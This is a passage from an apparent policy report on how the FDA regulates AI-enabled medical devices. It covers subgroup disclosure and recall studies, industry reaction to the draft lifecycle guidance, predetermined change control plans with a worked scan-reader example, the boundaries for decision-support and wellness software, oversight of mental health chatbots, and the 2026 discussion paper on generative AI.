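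Later summaries give little more detail. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, published in December 2025, covers the 168 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. Summaries for 15.5% of them reported race or ethnicity, and summaries for less than a fifth gave complete sensitivity and specificity figures.

Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 public summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six aspects of trustworthy AI, including fairness, robustness and explainability. They excluded 586 in which they found nothing relevant and analyzed the other 519. Of these, 25% had evidence on fairness, such as results by subgroup. That figure overstates how common such evidence is, because it leaves out the summaries with nothing relevant. If none of the excluded summaries had any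 evidence on fairness, the share is 130 out of 1,105, or 12%.

Among the summaries that Salih and colleagues analyzed, the share with fairness evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. Companies may have started following the lifecycle draft in 2025, but the rise began well before then. Reporting across all six aspects did not noticeably improve.

All these studies examine only public information. The FDA may have received subgroup results that the public summaries omit, so the figures are strong evidence of poor disclosure but much weaker evidence of poor testing.

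Recalls come closer to showing whether the testing was adequate, though a recalled product often needs only a correction, such as a software patch, and can stay on the market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, and 43% of the events occurred within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

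Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link between missing clinical studies and recalls. They followed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, 43 of which had a recall. The raw figures are similar to those of Lee and colleagues, with recalls for 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But in a model that adjusted for many other features, devices with missing study information had only 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study, and the interval (0.84 to 3.52) includes no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as evidence of higher risk, because they required only an 80% probability that the effect was real.

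Hardware may explain part of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues found that companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software. A scanner, for example, can be recalled for a faulty cable. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, so their estimate of 2.8 is too high if hardware products are also less likely to have a clinical study. But Ren and colleagues used a method that shrinks weak associations, and with only 43 recalled devices it may have shrunk a real one. A link between missing validation and recalls is plausible, but nobody has yet measured its size well.

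Companies could follow the lifecycle draft completely and still not test their devices on patient outcomes. The title of an August 2026 article describes this gap: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. In the draft, the FDA mentions outcome studies as one possible kind of evidence, but for a diagnostic device it mainly wants to know whether the diagnosis is right.

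### What the industry and doctors said about the draft

The FDA received 46 comments by the April 2025 deadline, according to *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* (Eglovitch, 2025). The two main trade associations, the Advanced Medical Technology Association (AdvaMed) and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), wanted extensive changes. MDMA asked for a second draft with another round of comments. CDRH has since listed the document for final publication, so it has apparently decided against a second draft.

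Both associations objected to a single approach for all AI. AdvaMed argued that it would burden makers of simple, low-risk products and provide too little oversight of the products that need it most. The associations proposed limiting the guidance to deep learning, which uses large neural networks, and leaving simpler models such as linear regression and decision trees to the FDA's existing guidance on device software.

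They are right about some of the contents. Training curves, for example, mean little for a decision tree that fits on one page, and a doctor can follow such a tree without a heat map. The FDA acknowledges that many of its recommendations may be specifically relevant to machine learning, particularly deep learning, and that it will decide what testing a device needs based on risk. But it doesn't separate the recommendations everyone should follow from those only some companies need, so a small manufacturer will probably follow them all.

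The associations' proposal is flawed because complexity is not the same as risk. A short formula that sets a patient's insulin dose can kill someone, while a deep network that sharpens an image for a radiologist may be fairly harmless. Much of what the FDA asks for also has nothing to do with complexity. A linear regression can fit patterns specific to one hospital, just as a neural network can. If the scan reader were a decision tree, its score of 16 out of 20 would have the same confidence interval. This is the best argument for broad guidance, and it applies to the most important parts, those on independent test data, results by subgroup and honest labeling.

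The associations also complained about duplication. MDMA pointed out that the FDA already has guidance on labeling, cybersecurity, software validation, monitoring after sale and user-interface design, and it wanted the repeated material removed. AdvaMed said that the FDA had not fully acknowledged the existing rules on risk management and quality systems. This is a little unfair, as the FDA devotes a section to how companies can reuse their quality-system records in a submission. But cross-references would be shorter, and two documents on the same subject tend to become inconsistent as the agency revises one and forgets the other.

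The Combination Products Coalition, which represents makers of products that combine a device with a drug or biological product, couldn't tell which of the draft's recommendations applied to the submission and which to a company's internal processes.

Doctors' groups mostly wanted the guidance finished or strengthened. The American Medical Association welcomed the labeling recommendations and urged the FDA to finalize them. The American College of Radiology noted that the FDA encouraged but did not require monitoring after sale, and had not clearly described mechanisms for it, such as periodic reports or outside audits. Later experience supports the radiologists' concern. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that vendors were responsible for ensuring that their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening."

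### What the final version has to settle

The FDA will have to decide how much to request for different devices. It could keep the broad scope and identify a core set of requests that applies to every AI-enabled device, with the rest depending on risk and the type of model. That would address most of the associations' objection without exempting simple but dangerous products.

Companies need to know how many patients per subgroup is reasonable and what happens when the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. A fixed minimum for every subgroup would be unworkable for rare diseases. The FDA could instead ask companies to state in advance how large a drop in performance they want to detect, and to collect more data after the device goes on sale for any subgroup too small to show it. This depends on monitoring, which is voluntary for most of the 96% of authorizations that come through 510(k).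 The FDA can't make monitoring a general legal duty through guidance, but it could specify when a reviewer should expect a monitoring plan.

The final guidance should also be clearer about how firm the recommendations are. MedTech Dive paraphrased Tarver as saying in the April 2026 talk that all AI algorithms are "required" to be trained on data that reflects the intended population. In the draft, the FDA only recommends representative data and lets companies justify gaps. If reviewers treat representative data as a requirement in practice, manufacturers would be better off knowing that.

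Some of the work is routine. The FDA promised in a footnote to update the draft's many citations to a quality-system regulation, which it largely replaced with an international standard, ISO 13485, on 2 February 2026.

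## Change plans authorized in advance: an earlier AI guidance that was finished

CDRH has already taken one AI guidance from a discussion paper to a final version, in five years and eight months. It covers change plans (formally "predetermined change control plans", or PCCPs), which let a manufacturer make a listed set of changes to a device without a new submission for each.

Companies wanted change plans because device law makes models awkward to improve. Companies usually improve a model by retraining it on more data. But the maker of a 510(k) device needs a new clearance before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining can easily do that, because the new model may give a different answer for the same patient. A company that retrained every quarter could face four reviews a year, so it is often easier to leave the model unchanged. Healthcare Dive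 described the AI devices on the market as "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change over time.

With a change plan, the FDA reviews the company's method for changing the device along with the device itself. If the company later follows that method and the new version passes the agreed tests, it can release that version without asking the FDA again. The company can also leave the plan unused or send in an ordinary submission instead.

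### The three parts of a plan

Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan starts with a description of modifications. This should be a short list of specific changes that the company can test, with a reason for each. "Improve the algorithm" would be too vague, but "retrain on scans from two more makes of scanner" might be acceptable. A company can also plan to retrain for better accuracy on the same kind of data, or to tune the model for a group of patients the device already covers but for whom data used to be scarce.

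The description should also cover how often updates will come, whether people or software will make them, and whether every customer will get the same version. A company that adapts its model to each of 200 hospitals will have 200 versions to test, label and monitor. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update automatically, but it suggests that companies set clear limits on these updates and discuss them with reviewers first.

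Next comes the modification protocol, which explains how the company will carry out each change. It has four components:

- **Data.** The company explains how it will collect new cases, who will decide the right answer for each, and how it will keep the test cases away from its developers. Reusing one test set for every update is risky, because the developers learn a little about it each time.
- **Retraining.** The company identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain number of new scans or signs of drift.
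- **Tests.** The company fixes the study design, the statistics and the pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the latest version and the original. Without the second comparison, a device could lose one percentage point at every update, always within tolerance, and end up much worse than the product the FDA reviewed.
- **Update procedure.** The company describes how it will install the new version, revise the labeling, tell users what has changed and monitor the results. It may also need a way to return to the previous version.

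The last part of the plan is the impact assessment, in which the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. For example, a faster model and a wider choice of scanners might each be harmless, but the faster model could perform poorly on noisy images from one of the new scanners.

Before releasing an update, the company produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted to the FDA and keeps it in its own quality records. This saves time, but the main weakness is that nobody outside the company checks the results before patients are exposed to the new version. The FDA therefore relies heavily on the company's quality system. It must refuse a plan in an application for premarket approval if the company's manufacturing breaks the quality rules. For a 510(k), it can refuse on those grounds only if the failure is likely to pose a serious risk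 to health.

A company doesn't risk much by proposing a plan. If the company and the reviewers can't agree on the plan, the company can withdraw it, and the FDA may still authorize the device.

### What a plan can't cover

By law, the device must stay within its intended use. The FDA generally wants it to stay within its "indications for use" as well, the more detailed statement of which condition the device addresses and in which patients. The agency finds most changes to the indications too hard to judge in advance, though it makes a few exceptions, such as adding a compatible device. Changes too minor to need a submission don't belong in a plan either, and the company just documents them.

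The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical products. One flags chest X-rays that may show a misplaced feeding tube, and its plan lets the company retrain the model and extend it to new X-ray machines. The company then uses the same images to train a model that detects collapsed lungs just as accurately. It still needs a new submission, because the plan doesn't cover collapsed lungs. In another example, software that detects when a patient becomes unstable can predict instability after retraining. This is an improvement, but the plan doesn't include a way to test predictions, so the company can't advertise the new ability without going back to the FDA.

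Even a listed change can fall outside the plan if the company departs from the protocol. In the FDA's ventilator example, the company retrains its software as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. If a company released such a version without one, the device would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

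### An update that passes and one that fails

The hypothetical scan reader for lung disease had a sensitivity of 90% in its final test. In this example, its specificity was 88%, and the FDA authorized it with a change plan. The company wants to sell it to hospitals that use either of two other makes of scanner, A and B, so the plan lets the company retrain the model on scans from each.

For each make, the protocol requires test scans from 300 patients with the disease and 600 without it, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The retrained model must also perform as well as before on the original scanners, within a stated margin. Suppose both updates meet this last condition.

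| Update | Diseased patients detected | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Healthy patients cleared | Specificity (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make A | 270 of 300 | 90% (86 to 93%) | 528 of 600 | 88% (85 to 90%) | Pass |
| Make B | 276 of 300 | 92% (88 to 95%) | 492 of 600 | 82% (79 to 85%) | Fail |

The company can release the update for make A immediately. It adds the scanner and the new figures to the labeling, tells its customers about the change and files the test records.

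The update for make B finds slightly more disease, but it raises 108 false alarms among the healthy patients, compared with 72 for make A. Its specificity of 82% is above the minimum, but the lower end of the interval, 79%, is below it, so the company must record a failure and may not release the update under the plan. The same 82% would have passed with 2,400 healthy patients, but the company fixed the sample size in advance and can't add patients just because it dislikes the result. It can't lower the minimum to 78% either, since a change to the plan generally needs the FDA's authorization.

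If the company finds that the test failed for a reason unrelated to the plan, such as a hospital exporting its images in the wrong format, it may run the test again. It could also submit the update in an ordinary 510(k) and argue that the extra detections are worth the extra false alarms, and a reviewer might well agree. In the meantime, existing customers keep the version they have.

### Five years and eight months

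| Date | Step | Months since the discussion paper |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Discussion paper | 0 |
| February 2020 | Early authorization with a change plan | 10 |
| January 2021 | Action plan | 21 |
| December 2022 | Statute | 44 |
| April 2023 | Draft guidance | 48 |
| December 2024 | Final guidance | 68 |
| August 2025 | Reissued final guidance | 76 |

In the 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed change plans and asked the public 18 questions about its framework. It then held public meetings on AI in medical imaging and on patients' trust, and in the 2021 action plan it promised to develop the framework further. It did not publish a draft until two years later.

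Congress wrote change plans into law on 29 December 2022. Under the new section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company does not need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval for a change that is consistent with an authorized plan. The law also keeps such changes from raising the standard that competitors must meet. A competitor that uses the scan reader as its predicate has to compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, without the update for make A.

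The FDA issued the draft guidance 95 days after the statute, so it had probably written much of the draft already. The final version took another 20 months, although King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) describes it as largely consistent with the draft. Among the changes, the FDA replaced "AI/ML-enabled" with "AI-enabled" in the title. CDRH had put the final version on its A-list for fiscal 2024 (RAPS, 2023) but missed that deadline by two months.

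The reissue is harder to explain. The FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents* dates it 18 August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes much the same contents as in 2024, including the flowchart and the example scenarios. The web page for the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lists no changes. The 2024 text took its definition of AI from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the FDA may just have been removing outdated references. Manufacturers should use the 2025 version in any case.

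CDRH has been slower with a separate guidance that extends change plans to devices without AI. It issued the draft on 22 August 2024 and planned to finalize it in fiscal 2026. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft on 8 September 2026, three weeks before the fiscal year ended. It is unclear whether CDRH finished it in time, but it could be the holdover Taylor counted among the fiscal 2027 priorities. The draft's limits are much like those for AI, with exceptions such as adding a new genetic variant to the indications of a class II product.

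Regulators in other countries are also adopting change plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, finalized a document on change plans for all medical software on 6 August 2026. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that the forum's plans have the same three parts as the FDA's and also confine changes to the original intended use. The forum warned that plans make the first review more complex for both manufacturers and regulators.

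### What the precedent suggests for generative AI

At the pace of the change-plan guidance, the FDA would follow its August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices with draft guidance in August 2030 and a final version in April 2032. CDRH has given itself only 13 months for the draft.

This could be realistic. Change plans were a new legal mechanism, and the FDA may have waited for Congress to give them a clear legal basis. Guidance on how to test a generative device needs no such mechanism. The 20 months the FDA took to finalize the draft guidance on change plans are probably a better guide, because Congress had already passed the statute by then. If the generative AI draft comes out on the last day of fiscal 2027 and takes as long to finalize, companies will have final guidance in about May 2029.

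Manufacturers may learn what the FDA wants well before a guidance is final. The agency accepted change plans before a statute or draft guidance covered them. In February 2020, it authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart, along with its change plan. By the time the FDA wrote the final guidance, it could base its recommendations on the plans it had reviewed, and it cited that experience to defend the protocol's four components.

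Generative AI could develop in the same way, and an early decision could matter more than guidance. The first software that writes radiology reports might well come through the De Novo route, and the FDA's special controls for it would apply to every later competitor. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA says it expects to set special controls when it authorizes an AI device with a change plan through De Novo, and that these controls may include requirements for the plan itself.

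But rules made this way favor companies that are already talking to the FDA. Everyone else has to work out the agency's reasoning from public summaries, which often leave out basic facts about the testing. The first applicant's product also shapes the rules, which may suit that product better than later ones. The process hasn't visibly started, since none of the AI devices authorized by September 2026 used generative AI.

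### When an outside supplier changes the model

A change plan works for the scan reader because the company controls the model, but many makers of generative devices won't control theirs. For example, a company's report-writing software might run on a foundation model rented from a supplier, and the supplier could release a new version.

If the supplier keeps the old version available, the company can run the tests in its protocol on the new one and switch only if it passes. The rest of the plan is hard to write because the FDA wants to know which parts of the model will change, why, and on what data, and often only the supplier knows. The company could instead propose to accept any successor from the same supplier that passes a thorough test. The FDA accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes, but "any successor" is hardly a specific modification, and a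 reviewer would have good reason to reject it.

The test is also harder to design than the scan reader's, which has two minimum figures for one disease. A new foundation model might describe fractures better but miss more bleeds, and the company would notice only if it tested for both.

A plan is of little use if the supplier changes the model without notice, because the device then changes before the company can test it. This looks like a departure from the protocol even though the company did nothing. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates that stay within limits the manufacturer has set, but here the supplier decides what changes. The company also has to discover the change, a problem the FDA takes up in the 2026 discussion paper, and by then doctors may already have used reports from the new version.

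Losing the old version could be worse. When the scan reader's update for make B failed, hospitals kept the existing version. If the supplier shuts down the old foundation model on a fixed date and the new one fails the test, the company has to get a new authorization before that date or take the product off the market. A contract that guarantees access to the old version for as long as a new review is likely to take would protect the company better than a longer list of changes. So would running a model on its own servers, where no supplier can replace it.

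## Which health software counts as a device: the January 2026 guidances

CDRH's two planned AI documents will apply only to devices. A company whose software isn't a device has no marketing submission to prepare and no change plan to write, however capable its model. On 6 January 2026 the FDA moved this boundary a little by revising two guidance documents, one on software that supports health professionals' decisions and one on wellness products. (The August discussion paper on generative AI left the boundary alone.)

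Some health software isn't a device, either because it doesn't meet the definition or because Congress has excluded it. Other software is a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirements, a policy known as enforcement discretion. A company can sell either kind without review, but the FDA can end its enforcement discretion by revising a guidance document. Excluded decision support software is better protected. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the government can return it to device rules by issuing a formal order after taking comments, if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

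The FDA issued both revisions in final form without asking for comments first. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called this unusual for changes of this size. Commissioner Martin Makary said in a video that the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, though the guidances hardly mention it.

### The four criteria for decision support

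Clinical decision support covers everything from drug-interaction alerts to lists of possible diagnoses. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded a software function from the definition of a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
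2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first two criteria concern the type of input data. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern, so software that analyzes the stream is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two, but it counts even five consecutive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern.

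For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the software works, the data behind it and the results of any validation studies. The software should also tell the doctor if some of the patient's information is missing. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the doctor has no time to check its suggestions. The FDA is worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure.

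### What the FDA changed for decision support

The FDA can change its interpretation of the criteria but not the criteria themselves. Critics of the previous guidance, from 2022, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

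The most important change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. The FDA still thinks such software fails the third criterion, because a single specific output directs the doctor instead of supporting them. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now exercises enforcement discretion. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that predicts the risk of future heart problems. If the heart software predicted a problem within the next 24 hours, it would also fail the fourth criterion and have to meet device requirements.

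Even that limit isn't firm. At a March town hall, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (FDA, 2026), FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that a prediction of harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily fail. The FDA also offers no test for whether only one option is appropriate. Doctors could often choose among several antibiotics, for example. The developer will have to make that judgment, and the FDA won't check it before the product goes on sale.

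The FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion for software that drafts a report summary from a radiologist's own findings, even if the summary includes a specific diagnostic recommendation. If the software also analyzes the image, it is a device that the FDA intends to oversee. A generative model is an obvious way to build either product. A company whose software works only from the radiologist's findings may never need the generative AI guidance, but one whose software analyzes the scan will.

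The other changes are smaller. Vital signs taken at separate visits generally no longer count as a pattern. The FDA also moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, and it reissued the document on 29 January to delete two leftover references. Because the new enforcement discretion excuses only a failure of the third criterion, it does not cover an urgent alarm such as one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

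### Wellness products and their sensors

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that companies offer only for general wellness. CDRH doesn't intend to examine whether these products are devices or to enforce device requirements, including the duty to report injuries. The 2016 law went further for software, so a function for encouraging a healthy lifestyle isn't a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease.

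Whether an app counts as a device depends a lot on how the company describes it. A company may say that an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety," but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder.

The main change in 2026 was for wearables. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) explains that the policy now expressly includes noninvasive products that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose. The company can't claim clinical accuracy, present the product as a substitute for an authorized device or offer it for guiding treatment. If the readings look like clinical values, the company must have validated them, but its own testing can be enough. The product may suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is out of range, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

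This policy still excludes anything that pierces the skin as too risky. The FDA's example is a glucose wearable with microneedles, which doesn't qualify even though its maker sells it only for learning about food and warns people with diabetes not to use it.

### Four products against the criteria

| Product | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
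| Treatment options with sources, for a doctor | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets if the doctor can check the basis | Not a device |
| Scan reader | Fails | Fails | Possibly fails | Makes no difference | Device |
| Dexcom's generative feature | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | No exclusion as decision support |
| General chatbot asked about symptoms | Meets for text | Mostly meets | Fails | Fails | No exclusion, but usually no medical intended use |

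**The list of treatment options** is the kind of product Congress had in mind, and the FDA describes two examples. The first, which ranks cancer drugs, isn't a device. It gives the doctor the full reports of the studies behind the ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The second ranks depression treatments in much the same way but does neither of these things, so it is a device.

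A large language model could produce such a list. At the town hall, Deoras said that software using one may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. That takes more than adding citations, because a company that rents a foundation model may not know what data its supplier trained it on, and a model can cite a paper that had no influence on its answer. The doctor can still read the paper and judge whether it supports the recommendation. The main open question for generative decision support is whether that is enough to count as independent review.

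**The scan reader** for lung disease fails the first criterion because it analyzes a medical image. It would still be a device even if it offered the radiologist a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Using ordinary photographs would not change this, because the FDA treats any image as medical once software analyzes it for a medical purpose.

Dexcom's generative AI feature is harder to classify. Dexcom sells Stelo, an over-the-counter glucose sensor for adults who don't take insulin, including people with type 2 diabetes. The FDA's *Special 510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the sensor as a class II device. In 2024 Dexcom began using generative AI to write the app's weekly reports, which relate users' habits to their glucose levels and offer tips. The decision support exclusion can't apply because the software analyzes a stream of readings and advises consumers.

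Dexcom told MedTech Dive that it had evaluated the feature under FDA guidance and that no premarket submission was required. Two arguments could support this. Tips on diet, exercise and sleep could count as a separate wellness function, although some users have diabetes and the new policy on noninvasive sensors doesn't cover a sensor that goes under the skin. Or the feature could be a change to a cleared device that is too minor to need a new 510(k). According to NBC Miami, Dexcom says the reports give no medical advice, but it is exploring whether the technology could predict potential problems. Both arguments are reasonable for the current feature but would be weaker for one that makes such predictions.

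**The general chatbot** fails the third criterion when a member of the public asks it about a rash and a fever, because it advises a patient. If the user uploads a photograph of the rash, the chatbot probably fails the first criterion as well. The FDA states that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Taken literally, that statement would cover every chatbot that answers health questions.

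In practice, general chatbots avoid device regulation without needing the exclusions, which matter only if a product has a medical intended use. The FDA judges intended use from the company's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, according to the agency's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). A company that sells an assistant for everything from recipes to tax questions can say it doesn't offer the assistant for diagnosis. If it sold the same model as a symptom checker for patients, it would probably be selling a device. Because the FDA also considers design and circumstances, it has some room to discount a disclaimer, but MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots were still outside the agency's purview.

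### Mental health chatbots and the November 2025 meeting

This way of deciding which software counts as a device is hardest to sustain in mental health. Nearly a quarter of people who use large language models have used one for their mental health, according to a study cited by MedTech Dive. The FDA has never reviewed most of the tens of thousands of mental health apps. By November 2025, it had authorized fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, none of which used AI.

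On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would cover only products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions, which left out general chatbots.

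The FDA described a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The committee thought it could widen access and shorten waits, but might also miss signs of self-harm, give unsafe advice or encourage dependence. Members wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list, and outcomes beyond a standard depression questionnaire, including how often the chatbot missed a safety problem. They also suggested testing it first under a clinician's oversight. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds practical ideas, such as a one-tap button that connects the patient to help and a label warning against overuse.

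The committee grew more cautious as the FDA removed the safeguards. It would consider over-the-counter sale only for people with a diagnosis and mild symptoms. It saw much greater risk in a chatbot that diagnosed depression by itself, because diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal thoughts, which members agreed current AI could not do reliably. A chatbot that diagnosed and treated several conditions was riskier still. For patients aged 21 or younger, the committee wanted large pediatric trials and continuous oversight by clinicians, even with a prescription.

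The best evidence at the meeting came from Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built a chatbot called Therabot. Early versions, trained on support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective answers. The team then wrote its own training material with experts, and the new version improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomized trial. But staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the trial can't show how safe the chatbot would be on its own. Later that day, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. Her claim seems too strong given Jacobson's trial, but it is fair for unsupervised products.

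Speakers disagreed most about wellness apps. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI presented Ash, an app for people dealing with stress and relationship problems, and argued that such products can remain low-risk under the existing rules. Hull said Ash repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose them. Zuckerman objected to the distinction between wellness products and devices in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*. According to the minutes, Zuckerman's reason was that vulnerable users may move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

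Zuckerman describes the users more accurately. A person who downloads an app for stress can become suicidal during a conversation, however the company markets it. Disclaimers may not help much either. Trainum said that people often ignore frequent alerts, and committee member Tom Maddox argued that reminders alone can't overcome automation bias.

The law, though, favors Hull. The wellness guidance covers only low-risk products, and the FDA could argue that a chatbot that may encourage self-harm doesn't qualify. But the 2016 exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software doesn't mention risk. If the company really offers its app only for everyday stress, the app may not be a device the FDA can regulate.

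The agency also exercises enforcement discretion for some software for psychiatric patients, including apps that teach people with a diagnosed condition a daily coping skill and apps that offer motivation to people recovering from addiction. Separately, its TEMPO pilot lets some companies offer mental health products before authorization. Guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices was only on the under-construction list for fiscal 2026.

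### A petition to skip some 510(k) submissions

Harrison.ai, which makes software that reads chest X-rays and brain scans, accepted that its products were devices but wanted to submit fewer of them for review. Its October 2025 petition covered four types of radiology software that detect or diagnose abnormalities or move urgent scans up the queue. The petition would have let a manufacturer that already held a clearance add new capabilities without another 510(k) if it monitored the product after sale, trained users and met transparency requirements.

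In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company expects a US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and says AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. Software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once is available abroad, but manufacturers can't easily get it through a US review system that requires evidence for each finding.

Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the 45 or more comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pointed out that the exemption would cover entirely new products, including ones with novel designs and data sources, as well as updates to old ones.

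The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. It said one clearance doesn't show that a company can develop the next product properly, since a new use may need different data, expertise and reference standards. It also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice errors. On a screening mammogram, for instance, a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Each company would have designed its own monitoring plan, but the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate those plans.

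Over several years, the FDA put every 510(k) for one type of detection software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA cited this as proof that experienced companies still make mistakes, while Harrison.ai cited it as a sign that the agency expects too much. Settling the matter would require knowing how often the holds led to a safer product rather than just more documentation, but the holds do count against an exemption based on experience alone.

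The FDA suggested that companies use change plans instead. These would help with updates, but generally not with detecting new conditions, which is what Harrison.ai wanted most. The company therefore has a point when it says that change plans don't solve its problem, even if its own solution gave up too much. (The September 2026 notice about the same exemption may mean that the question is open again.)

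### Keeping out of the FDA's reach, or extending it

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", so companies concentrate on administrative work or on following up under established guidelines until the FDA explains what it will want.

This is sensible for each company, and administrative software can save doctors a lot of time. But it also gives the FDA little experience with generative devices, which makes it harder for the agency to write the guidance these companies are waiting for. Some firms would prefer the agency to lead. Sharif Vakili, chief executive of UpDoc, which uses AI to follow up with patients between visits, warned that the alternative was a patchwork of regulations, or bad actors followed by a hasty reaction.

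Clinicians and patient groups are more concerned about the products already in use. Kellie Owens, the medical ethicist at New York University, called commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Sneha Dave, who runs Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, urged the FDA at the November meeting to regulate AI companions as devices. The group's policy director, Luis Gil Abinader, has since asked for more oversight of companions and chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health.

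Abinader's request addresses the actual risk, because a lonely teenager doesn't choose a chatbot by its intended use. But device law starts from intended use, so the FDA probably couldn't grant the request through guidance, and Congress would have to act. Treating every general chatbot as a device could also backfire, because companies might make their chatbots refuse health questions, including from people who have no doctor to ask.

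Two researchers, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, reported at the meeting that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists, and made the narrower request that the FDA act against deceptive therapeutic claims. That would fit existing law much better, since a company whose product offers therapy under a false license can hardly say the product has no medical purpose. It would be harder for the FDA to act where a user, not the company, told the chatbot to play a therapist.

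## The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI: rating risk and testing before sale

The best evidence of what CDRH may put in its draft guidance on generative AI is the discussion paper it published on 18 August 2026. In 30 pages and 26 numbered questions, the FDA sketches a way to rate the risk of a generative device and a way to test it before sale, loosely modeled on how the medical profession tests doctors. (It also covers monitoring, foundation models and AI agents.)

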